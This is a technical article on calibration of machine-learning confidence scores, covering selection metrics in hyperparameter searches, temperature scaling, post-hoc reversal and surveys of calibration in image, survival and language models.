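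A noisy metric does more damage in a large search, because the winner among thousands of candidates owes part of its score to luck. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search drops a candidate for one that looks better on validation data but is worse on new data, which they call overtuning. They reanalysed seven published collections of searches, leaving out searches that could hardly have improved on the starting settings. About 60% of the remaining searches showed no overtuning, but in about 10% it left the final settings no better than the first ones tried. That share was above 15% in two of the collections.

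Schneider and colleagues warn especially about small datasets. They also describe a remedy from earlier research that takes little extra computation: drawing a new split into training and validation data for each candidate, so that no candidate can win just because it suits one particular validation set.

Log loss has a weakness of its own, though. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* gives an example from a dataset of car ratings, where a decision tree beat a random forest (an average of many trees) on accuracy but lost badly on log loss. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports these figures:

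| Model | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.7% | 3.00 |
| Random forest | 90.4% | 0.34 |

The paper treats this as a reason to prefer log loss when decisions depend on probabilities. But the tree's log loss is almost exactly its error rate of 8.33% times 36, which is the log loss for a wrong answer given with full certainty when the software replaces a probability of zero with about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. So the tree evidently gave nearly every answer with complete certainty. Lowering its confidence to 0.917 throughout, and dividing the rest evenly among the other three ratings, would reduce its log loss to about 0.38, close to the forest's. Nearly all of the gap between the two models is therefore calibration error, which is easy to remove and so is a poor basis for choosing a model that will be recalibrated anyway.

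### Choosing by log loss after temperature scaling

Berta and colleagues propose recalibrating every candidate before comparing them. For a single training run, the procedure is:

1. After each epoch, run the network on the validation set and store the logits.
2. Find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on those logits.
3. Record that lowest loss, which is an estimate of the refinement error.
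4. After training, keep the epoch with the lowest recorded loss and divide its logits by the temperature found for it.

A search over settings works the same way, recording one loss for each candidate. In the two-bell-curve example, choosing by ordinary log loss would have selected the original over the most overconfident tuned model, but choosing by log loss after temperature scaling selects the tuned one.

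The extra step takes little computation. Log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so its slope crosses zero only once, and Berta and colleagues find that point by halving an interval 30 times. If the network gets every validation example right, larger logits always lower the loss, and the search pushes T towards zero. To prevent this, they mix a uniform distribution into the predicted probabilities with weight 1/(N+1), where N is the number of validation examples.

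Fitting T and measuring the loss on the same examples makes the recorded loss slightly too low. A version with five-fold cross-validation avoided this but worked no better. Fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting.

### Stopping experiments on photographs

They tested the method with two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a wider ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each network for 300 epochs, set aside a tenth of the training images for validation, and repeated every run ten times. From each run they took the best epoch by each of four metrics and applied temperature scaling to all of them. The table shows the log loss on the test images.

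| Dataset | Network | Log loss | Brier score | Accuracy | Log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN | WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

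On CIFAR-100, log loss after scaling was clearly the best selection metric for both networks, with a gain of about 3% over ordinary log loss. Elsewhere it was best or within 0.001 of the best.

Surprisingly, selecting by accuracy led to a slightly lower final log loss on both CIFAR datasets than selecting by log loss itself. Stopping on ordinary log loss ends training too early, before the network has finished learning to separate the classes. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 94.6% at the epoch with the best validation log loss, against 95.1% with any of the other three metrics. The epoch with the best accuracy comes later, when the logits are larger, but temperature scaling then shrinks them. So for these networks, stopping on accuracy does little harm as long as someone recalibrates them afterwards. On SVHN, accuracy was the worst of the four metrics for both networks,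 although the differences were about as large as the uncertainty.

Berta and colleagues recommend the Brier score to people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, because it reacts less to sudden changes in calibration. The Brier score closely matched their temperature-fitting method on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but was no better than log loss on CIFAR-100.

### A search with 30 random configurations

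Choosing an epoch from a single run is an easy test, because the late epochs of one run resemble each other. The second experiment was closer to an ordinary hyperparameter search. It used 196 tabular datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 rows and three kinds of model: a plain neural network, a more elaborate one called RealMLP, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

For each dataset, Berta and colleagues made five random splits into 64% training, 16% validation and 20% test data. On each split, they trained 30 random configurations of each model. For the plain network, the configurations varied the learning rate, dropout and weight decay, and for RealMLP they also varied label smoothing, among other settings. The researchers used each metric to select a configuration and its best epoch from the same 30 training runs, so any difference in the results comes from the metric alone.

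On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows, selecting by log loss after temperature scaling usually gave a lower test loss than selecting by ordinary log loss. Selecting by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. It also often gave a very low AUC, which agrees with the drug-activity experiment. The models selected by accuracy were therefore often worse at separating the classes, so the scale of their logits was not the only problem.

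Two differences probably help explain why choosing by accuracy worked for photographs but failed here, though Berta and colleagues don't discuss this. The 30 configurations differ much more than the epochs of one run do, so a bad choice does more harm. And on many tabular datasets, such as records of which customers cancel a contract, nobody can predict the outcome with certainty, so two models can agree on nearly every answer while one estimates the probabilities much better. On CIFAR-10, where almost every photograph has one clearly correct label, a network that estimates the probabilities better usually also gives more right answers.

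Selecting by log loss after scaling also produced higher test accuracy, on average, than selecting by ordinary log loss, and sometimes higher than selecting by accuracy itself. Selecting by accuracy can do worse because the validation accuracy of 30 candidates is a noisy guide to their accuracy on new data, and a less noisy measure of how well they separate the classes can be a better guide.

The advantage over ordinary log loss was apparent only in datasets with at least about 10,000 rows, or 1,600 validation examples. With fewer, the results were too noisy to favour either metric, and Berta and colleagues warn that their estimate may overfit a small validation set. The MAO-A validation set has fewer than 600 compounds, well below 1,600.

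### Rankings that reverse after training

Temperature scaling can change which of two candidates has the lower log loss, and other steps that engineers apply to trained networks can also change which has the lower error. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (Ranjan, Garg and colleagues, 2024) studies this effect for temperature scaling, averaging the weights from all epochs so far, and averaging the logits of several separately trained networks. It defines post-hoc reversal as a case where the candidate that was worse before such a step is better after it.

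Their clearest example for a hyperparameter search is the learning-rate schedule. They trained networks to recognise 62 types of land use in satellite images, using a constant rate, an exponentially decaying one or cosine annealing. The constant rate was the worst of the three straight out of training but the best after weight averaging and temperature scaling. At epoch 50, temperature scaling alone reversed the order of the constant and cosine schedules on log loss. A search that compared the networks before these steps would have rejected the schedule that gave the best final model.

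The best network size can also change when networks are combined. On a version of CIFAR-10 with many wrong labels, a ResNet with about a sixth of the standard width had the lowest error on its own. For a combination of eight networks, the best width was about five times larger.

The remedy is to apply weight averaging and temperature scaling to every candidate during the search and select by the result. The table compares this with the usual practice of choosing an epoch first and applying both steps afterwards. The log-loss columns use epochs chosen by validation log loss, and the error columns use epochs chosen by validation error.

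| Dataset | Wrong labels | Log loss, usual → new | Error, usual → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | About 0% | 0.269 → 0.270 | 9.1% → 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 17% | 0.968 → 0.907 | 27.1% → 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | About 40% | 1.483 → 1.443 | 46.1% → 44.1% |
| Satellite images | Unknown | 1.627 → 1.554 | 42.7% → 39.9% |

The order of the steps made no difference with clean labels, but with wrong labels, selecting the epoch after averaging and recalibrating lowered the error by two to three percentage points. The error rates are so high partly because the test labels contain the same mistakes. On the satellite images, the usual practice of selecting first led to a badly chosen epoch. Averaging and recalibrating the network from that epoch raised the log loss above the 1.583 measured without these steps.

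Ranjan and colleagues trace the reversal to how networks learn mislabelled examples. A network keeps learning useful patterns from clean examples while it memorises the wrong labels, and the memorising hides the progress. Its predictions on mislabelled training images changed between epochs about twice as often as those on clean ones, so averaging over epochs cancels much of what it memorised. Temperature scaling addresses the other part of the problem, the growing logits, and in their runs the best temperature rose steadily with the number of epochs.

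The same reversal appeared when they fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on chat conversations. The raw model got worse at predicting the next word between the first and second epochs, while the averaged and recalibrated one got better.

### Ranking metrics in recent benchmarks

Many searches select models by a ranking metric such as AUC instead of accuracy. Recent work has tested this most thoroughly in survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. The usual metric there is the concordance index, roughly the share of pairs of cases that the model puts in the right order. Like AUC, it ignores the size of the predicted probabilities.

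In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) ran grid searches for ten methods on 49 datasets. They selected the winner of each search separately by the concordance index, the Brier score averaged over time, and the error in the predicted time. The table shows the estimated effect of switching from the concordance index to the Brier score for eight of the methods. In the last two columns, a negative change is an improvement.

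| Method | Type | Concordance index | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | +0.001 | −0.083 | −92% |
| SurvTRACE | Neural network | +0.002 | −0.068 | −86% |
| DeepHit | Neural network | −0.001 | −0.032 | −53% |
| CoxTime | Neural network | +0.002 | −0.020 | −42% |
| DeepSurv | Neural network | +0.009 | −0.020 | −27% |
| CoxKAN | Neural network | −0.006 | −0.005 | −8% |
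| Random survival forest | Averaged trees | 0.000 | −0.001 | −4% |
| CoxNet | Linear | −0.009 | −0.002 | −15% |

For the first five methods, the switch greatly improved the probabilities and barely worsened the ranking. For the last three, the changes in Brier score and calibration error were too small to distinguish from zero. The simpler methods probably have few settings that change the confidence without also changing the order of the cases, so it matters less which metric researchers use to choose the winner. Dening and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks almost never varied the selection metric. Neural networks' reputation for poor probabilities may therefore come partly from how researchers tuned them.

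*The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026) shows how a search can produce this damage. One of the training losses it tested has an adjustable term that rewards correct ranking. The median weight on that term was 0.41 when the search selected by the Brier score and 0.71 when it selected by the concordance index. Selecting by the concordance index improved that index by a median of 0.0018 but worsened the Brier score by 0.0117. The paper draws no conclusion about calibration itself, because its two calibration measures disagreed.

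A similar problem came up in research on reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared methods of estimating whether such a model's answer is right, and tuned each method with up to 100 trials. Most of the answers were right, so accuracy would have been a misleading target. In preliminary runs, tuning for AUC alone often produced very poor calibration, so the final search used a score that put a weight of 0.6 on AUC and the rest on calibration. Any such weight is somewhat arbitrary, and part of the compromise may have been unnecessary. Recalibrating each candidate before scoring it would remove much of the calibration error without changing the order of the answers, which determines AUC.

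## Evidence from large image and language models

The experiments described so far each cover a few networks and tasks. Other researchers have surveyed hundreds of trained models, which makes it possible to check whether more accurate networks generally have worse confidence scores. The idea that they do dates from 2017, when Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the older five-layer LeNet, but much worse calibrated. Some researchers later interpreted this as a trend that would continue as networks grew.

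In the surveys, higher accuracy goes with better calibration in some types of network and worse calibration in others. The training recipe seems to matter at least as much as size.

### Model families on ImageNet

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families, where a family is one design in several sizes. Their main comparison covers these seven:

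| Family | Type of network | Main source of training data |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | ImageNet |
| BiT | Convolutional (ResNet) | Large labelled photo collections |
| ResNeXt-WSL | Convolutional | Social media images with hashtags |
| SimCLR | Convolutional (ResNet) | Images without labels |
| CLIP | Convolutional or transformer | Images with accompanying text |
| ViT | Transformer | Large labelled photo collections |
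| MLP-Mixer | Neither | Large labelled photo collections |

Convolutional networks scan an image with small filters, while transformers compare patches of the image with one another. All the model families except CLIP had their final training on ImageNet. CLIP classifies a photograph by matching it to class names.

ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks of 2017. The differences between families became clearer after temperature scaling. At any given accuracy, ViT models had a lower ECE than BiT models, which had a lower ECE than SimCLR models.

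Within most families, the old pattern persisted in a weaker form, with larger models making fewer errors but having a somewhat higher ECE. The larger of two ViT models, for example, had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, compared with 19.4% and 1.0% for the smaller one. ResNeXt-WSL was the exception, since its larger models were better on both measures. Choosing the largest network in a family will therefore usually make calibration slightly worse, but switching to a better family can improve both accuracy and calibration.

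The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared two sizes of BiT model pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively, and the larger model's was 2.7%, 3.1% and 2.4%.

Pretraining length, the factor in the survey closest to a tuned hyperparameter, did affect calibration. A separate model was trained for each length with its own complete learning-rate schedule, so the comparison avoids the problem of unfinished schedules. For one large BiT model, longer pretraining lowered the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Calibration also worsened in the CIFAR experiments, but by much more, probably because the models in the survey see millions of different images and can't fit them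 all as closely as a ResNet fits the 45,000 training images of CIFAR-100.

Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture explains much of the difference in calibration between model families, since the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) disputes this. It found that ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was better calibrated on ImageNet than a transformer when both learned from labelled images. CLIP models also had a higher ECE than the label-trained ones on drawings and sculptures of the ImageNet classes, although CLIP was more accurate on those images. The paper concludes that the training data and the loss could matter more than the architecture. That seems plausible, because each family in the 2021 survey had its own training recipe, so comparing families can't separate the effect of architecture from that of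 training.

### Does a small difference in ECE matter?

Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a hospital should prefer if one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. They assumed doctors would check the images on which the model was least confident. The largest BiT model had an error rate 8 points lower than the smallest, while the smallest had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total cost of mistakes and checks unless doctors checked more than 70% of the images.

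But this test sets the share of checked images in advance, so the result depends on the order of the confidence scores and hardly at all on their size. The result would be much the same if the larger model were badly overconfident. Calibration matters when the hospital uses a fixed threshold, such as accepting every answer with a score above 0.95, because an overconfident model would then let through too many doubtful answers. With an ECE difference of only 0.9 points, the more accurate model would probably do better there too. That may not hold for the pain network, whose ECE rose by more than its accuracy.

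### How the number of bins can reverse the result

After temperature scaling, the BiT models' expected calibration error (ECE) varied almost linearly with their error rate. Whether the line sloped up or down depended on the number of bins used to calculate ECE.

The reason is the chance gap described in the first section, which is larger for models that are less confident and less accurate. Minderer and colleagues used 40,000 test images in 100 bins, or 400 images per bin. With bins of that size, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average gap of 1.6 percentage points at a confidence of about 0.8 and 0.4 points at about 0.99. Many of the recalibrated models had ECEs between 1% and 3%, so chance may account for a good part of those ECEs.

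This noise makes less accurate models look worse calibrated, so it can't explain why the larger, more accurate models in a family had a higher ECE. If anything, it hid part of that difference. It may, however, have exaggerated the calibration advantage of the more accurate families. Minderer and colleagues also compared the families using the Brier score, log loss and other versions of ECE, and the same families generally did better.

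### Hundreds of public models

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, tested 523 ImageNet classifiers from two public libraries. Within a single architecture, accuracy was strongly correlated with expected calibration error (ECE), but the direction of the correlation depended on the architecture. As networks became larger and more accurate, ECE rose in DLA, a convolutional design, but fell in XCiT, a transformer design.

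They also compared pairs of models that differed only in one training method. Distillation, the teacher-and-student training described in the section on label smoothing, improved ECE the most. It often helped even when the teacher's confidence scores were much worse than the student's final scores. Engineers mainly use distillation to make small networks more accurate, so this is another case where a change made for accuracy can help calibration.

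High accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But the transformer was more than 95% accurate on the half of the images where it was most confident, while the EfficientNet couldn't reach 95% however few of its most confident answers were counted. A user who needed at least 95% accuracy on the answers they accepted would be better off with the transformer.

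*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of 326 models, describes the correlation between accuracy and calibration error as negative, the opposite of the 2017 pattern. But it lists only three properties that correlate significantly with calibration error, and accuracy isn't one of them. The safest reading is that accuracy is a very weak predictor of calibration across such a mixed collection of models.

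Some comparisons within the collection are more informative. Networks trained on the larger ImageNet-21k had about 40% less calibration error than the same architectures trained on ordinary ImageNet, and were two to three points more accurate. More data made no difference in the BiT results, but those figures are for recalibrated models, while Hesse and colleagues measured the raw scores. More data may have brought the logits closer to the right scale, which temperature scaling would have done anyway.

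Models that learn from images and text together were less accurate than the corresponding networks trained on labelled images (74% against 81%). Their confidence scores were also less trustworthy, with a calibration error nearly eight times as high.

### Every design in a search space

Public models differ in their data, training length and loss as well as their architecture, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of these. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, avoided much of this problem by using networks from NATS-Bench, a collection built for research on automatic architecture search. Its creators defined a limited set of designs and trained all of them.

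Tao and colleagues count 117,702 networks, made by training each of 39,234 designs separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet. Of these designs, 6,466 differ in the connections between layers and were trained for 200 epochs. The other 32,768 differ in the number of filters per layer and were trained for 90 epochs.

Researchers compared accuracy and calibration across 6,466 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Among networks with accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones had lower expected calibration error (ECE), but there was no clear pattern across the full set. The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration go together only among highly accurate networks, and that this challenges the supposed trade-off between the two.

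The limit on overconfidence may explain much of this pattern. A network that gives every answer with 99% confidence has an ECE of 8% if its accuracy is 91%, and 5% if its accuracy is 94%. ECE falls only because the network makes fewer errors, and its confidence in the remaining ones is just as high. Weaker designs may be unable to fit their training images, so they can make many mistakes without having near-100% confidence. The pattern disappears once these designs are included.

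The study also compares architectures under a fixed recipe, whereas tuning changes the recipe for a fixed architecture. A correlation between ECE and error across architectures, whether positive as found here or negative, therefore does not show what happens when someone trains one of them for twice as long.

The effect of size depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, calibration got worse over the first few size groups and then improved. On the small ImageNet, which is harder, it got worse with size, and ECE rose from about 3% for the narrowest networks to 8% for the widest. Only the ImageNet result agrees with the 2017 experiments that varied width alone. One explanation is that even the wide networks make many mistakes on the harder images, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by more.

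Good calibration also didn't carry over from one dataset to another. A network's rank by ECE on CIFAR-10 was a poor predictor of its rank on CIFAR-100. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, rankings on CIFAR-10 and the small ImageNet were even negatively correlated. An engineer therefore can't assume that a design that was well calibrated on a public benchmark will be well calibrated on other data.

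Tao and colleagues suggest choosing networks by a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{ECE})}{\text{accuracy} + (1-\text{ECE})}$$

A network with 94% accuracy and an ECE of 4% scores 0.950, and one with 93% accuracy and an ECE of 1% scores 0.959. The second scores higher, although temperature scaling might remove most of the first one's calibration error without reducing its accuracy. In their data, the correlation between a network's ECE before and after temperature scaling was close to zero, so raw ECE is a poor guide to which network will be well calibrated after recalibration.

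### One architecture under an old and a new recipe

Comparing the same architecture trained with its original recipe and with a modern one would help show what tuning does. ResNet-50 is a good candidate because PyTorch distributes two sets of trained weights for it. The original set has an accuracy of 76.13% on ImageNet. The second set, trained for longer with label smoothing, mixup and a cosine schedule, is more accurate. There seems to be no published comparison of their expected calibration errors (ECEs).

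In a forum post titled *Significant Differences in the Confidence scores across IMAGENET1K_V1 and IMAGENET1K_V2 ResNet50*, a user reported that the top confidence score for one photograph was 99.8% with the old weights and 58.4% with the new ones. The user suspected a mistake because the new weights were supposed to be better, but training on softened targets should lower confidence. Label smoothing at the common value of 0.1 would still allow a score of about 90% on an easy image, so mixup or another part of the recipe probably contributed too. A single photograph can't show whether the new weights are underconfident or the old ones were overconfident.

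The closest published measurements come from Hesse and colleagues, who compared standard versions of 19 architectures with versions trained with A1, a 600-epoch recipe that Wightman and colleagues published in 2021. The results for the five plain ResNets are below, with the standard version first.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70% → 71% | 0.0018 → 0.0052 |
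| ResNet-34 | 73% → 76% | 0.0020 → 0.0051 |
| ResNet-50 | 76% → 80% | 0.0021 → 0.0034 |
| ResNet-101 | 77% → 81% | 0.0023 → 0.0028 |
| ResNet-152 | 78% → 82% | 0.0023 → 0.0028 |

In all five, the modern recipe raised accuracy and made calibration worse. But averaged over the 19 architectures, calibration error fell from 0.0044 to 0.0030, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that longer training improves calibration.

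The individual results suggest a different reading of that average:

| Change in accuracy under A1 | Architectures | Calibration worse | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 12 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| The same or lower | 7 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Where the new recipe raised accuracy, it usually harmed calibration. The average calibration error fell because a few architectures improved a great deal. All seven in the bottom row are EfficientNets, whose standard versions probably already used modern training methods, so the comparison for these networks is between two modern recipes rather than an old one and a new one. Hesse and colleagues warn that some of the standard recipes may overlap with the new ones.

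The calibration error here is the geometric mean of ordinary ECE and a second measure that covers all 1,000 classes, most of which get a probability near zero. That is probably why the values are so small. They can't be compared with the ECEs elsewhere, and they don't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The ResNet-50's ECE rose to about 1.6 times its old value if both measures changed by the same factor, or to 2.6 times if only the ECE changed.

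The recipe also replaces the usual log loss with one that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the hyperparameters aren't the only change. The ResNet-50's calibration error didn't rise or fall steadily with longer training. It was 0.0063 with a 100-epoch version of the recipe, 0.0027 with 300 epochs and 0.0034 with 600. One possible explanation is that the short run left the model underconfident and further training raised its confidence, but the paper doesn't show whether the model was over- or underconfident after each run.

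Some techniques in modern training recipes can improve calibration when used alone. In *On Mixup Training* (2019), Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on ImageNet. Label smoothing lowered both calibration error and overconfidence compared with ordinary training. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on the larger network but not on the ResNet-50, and its accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than the other methods'. Lowering confidence helped here because ordinary training had left these networks overconfident. A recipe that combines several such methods can lower confidence too far and make the model underconfident.

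### Underconfidence in recent image models

This appears to have happened in several widely used models. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three newer image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the Swin transformer). On ImageNet, the newer models were more accurate but had a clearly higher ECE. Their confidence was too low, the opposite of the error reported in 2017.

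| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Hekler and colleagues describe this as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and say it contradicts the 2021 survey. The trade-off looks less fundamental in the last column, where the more accurate model is also slightly better calibrated once both models have a suitable temperature. Most of ConvNeXt's calibration error therefore comes from the scale of its logits.

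They don't identify the cause, but they name architecture, pretraining data and regularisation as candidates and note that separating them would take large training experiments. The size of the error is at least consistent with label smoothing. If ConvNeXt's final training used the common smoothing value of 0.1, the softened-target formula gives an ECE of 0.1 × (0.862 − 0.001), or 8.6%, close to the measured 9.4%.

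There was already a similar case in the 2021 survey, where EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only strongly underconfident model family and the only one trained with label smoothing. To test the connection, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of smoothing. Some smoothing gave the lowest ECE before recalibration, but the network trained without it was best calibrated after temperature scaling. They recommend training without smoothing and then fitting a temperature, at least for people who care mainly about calibration.

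Despite their different results, both surveys fit the view that the training recipe determines whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The older survey consists mostly of model families trained without label smoothing, while the newer models were trained with much stronger regularisation. But six models are a small sample, and no one has yet retrained ConvNeXt with ordinary targets to see whether its underconfidence disappears.

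### Images unlike the training data

The surveys also tested models on images that differ from the training photographs. One standard test, ImageNet-C, adds blur, noise, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. Others use newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), drawings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), or photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them (ImageNet-A).

In the 2021 survey, error rates generally rose with the severity of the damage to the photographs, and so did ECE, because accuracy fell faster than confidence. ECE rose more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for the other model families. Larger models within a family had a slightly higher ECE on undamaged photographs but were usually better calibrated on badly damaged ones. Minderer and colleagues conclude that improving accuracy may also improve calibration on unfamiliar data.

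That is reasonable as an average, but it doesn't identify the best model in a particular case. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (2022) found that no model was the best calibrated in every test on changed data, and that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. Transformers did best in some of the tests and convolutional networks in others.

Hekler and colleagues found that the newer models' ECE instead fell as the damage to the images got worse, even though the models made more mistakes. The newer models' ECE was also 2.2 to 3.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original test photographs, while the older models' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

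When a model is underconfident on ordinary photographs, the gap between its accuracy and confidence can shrink on damaged ones because accuracy can fall faster than confidence. Suppose a model is right on 86% of ordinary photographs and has an average confidence of 77%, so its confidence is 9 points too low. On damaged photographs, its accuracy might drop to 75% and its average confidence to 71%. The gap shrinks to 4 points even though the model makes more mistakes. If accuracy drops further, the model can become overconfident.

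Minderer and colleagues had warned against reading this as good calibration. They argued that an underconfident model is biased towards a particular amount of change in the data, so its scores are wrong when there is less. For the same reason, a temperature fitted on ordinary photographs can make such a model's scores less reliable on badly damaged ones.

### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then further trained ConvNeXt, BEiT, the vision transformer and the ResNet on four medical datasets of breast ultrasounds, skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays, which range from 780 to 109,309 images. They chose the number of epochs, the learning rates and one detail of the last layers to maximize accuracy in cross-validation. All of these models were therefore tuned for accuracy, but the study has no untuned versions to compare them with.

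The pattern from ImageNet didn't carry over. On all four datasets, both old and new convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters suit the local patterns in medical images. When they applied 15 kinds of artificial corruption to the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

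ConvNeXt and BEiT returned to the older pattern after further training on a smaller dataset, even though they kept their architecture and started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. This is the study's best evidence on what causes the unusual behaviour on ImageNet, because architecture alone can't explain why their ECE fell on damaged photographs. Hekler and colleagues attribute the drop to the training method, in particular pretraining on huge numbers of similar images.

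The ultrasound results are weaker evidence than the others. The dataset has only 780 images for training, validation and testing combined, so the test set is small enough for chance alone to produce an ECE of several points. Still, it is fairly clear that a model's calibration on ImageNet is a poor guide to its calibration after someone adapts it to medical images.

### Fine-tuned and reward-trained language models

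Fine-tuning a language model can harm its calibration in the same way as training an image network for too long. The instruction-tuned models described in the section on label smoothing were more overconfident than the originals. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, attribute part of the problem to examples whose content the model had already learned, which they found cause overconfidence, while new material improves calibration. Log loss should produce this overconfidence because it keeps rewarding higher confidence in answers that are already right. The number of epochs and the choice of examples both affect how much fine-tuning harms calibration.

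Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards replaces the loss itself. The model works through a problem and gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Like accuracy, this reward doesn't depend on any confidence the model states, so the same answer gets the same reward whether the stated confidence is 60% or 99%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that such training often makes calibration worse, and they propose subtracting a Brier score from the reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new reward is y − (y − q)². If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

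$$p - \bigl[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For a given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. This highest reward is p², which rises with p, so the model gets the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and its true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if the stated confidence is 60%, but only 0.24 if it is 95%.

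Log loss is also a proper loss, but it would not work here in place of the Brier score. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn at best 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper score avoids this problem if it has a suitable weight in the reward. In their experiments, the Brier term greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

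In these results, the model writes out its confidence as a number, whereas an image classifier's score comes from its logits. The results also provide little evidence about hyperparameters, since the improvement came from changing what the training rewards. If a search over learning rates or epochs kept the right-or-wrong reward and selected by accuracy, neither the training nor the selection would take the stated confidence into account.

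## Repairing the confidence scores of a tuned model

Researchers disagree about how much the miscalibration from tuning matters. Some, including Berta and colleagues, see it as a minor problem because recalibration can remove it after training without changing the model's answers. Berta and colleagues advise using training and the hyperparameter search only to make the model better at telling the classes apart, and correcting the scale of the logits afterward.

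Others think training itself should produce good confidence scores. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) argues that temperature scaling doesn't improve the features a network learns. Joo and Chung add that the result depends on the quality of the held-out data, and that the network can't learn from that data. Müller and colleagues presented label smoothing as a way to calibrate networks without temperature scaling, and *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) makes a similar point. *LiST* (2026) is a more recent training method meant to produce networks that are both robust and calibrated from the start.

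### Temperature scaling on ten predictions

Suppose a two-class network makes ten predictions on validation data. In four of them, the larger logit exceeds the other by 6, and all four predictions are right. In another four, the gap is 4, and three are right. In the last two, the gap is 2, and one is right. The table shows how different temperatures change the confidence scores.

| Temperature | Confidence at a lead of 6 | At a lead of 4 | At a lead of 2 | Log loss |
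|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw scores) | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Share right | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | |

The log loss is lowest at a temperature of about 2.5. Average confidence there falls from 97% to 84%, much closer to the accuracy of 80%. The network still gives the same ten answers.

Setting the slope of the log loss to zero shows what the fitted temperature achieves. Write m for the lead, c for the confidence after scaling, and r for the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). At the best temperature,

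$$\sum_i m_i\,(c_i - r_i) = 0$$

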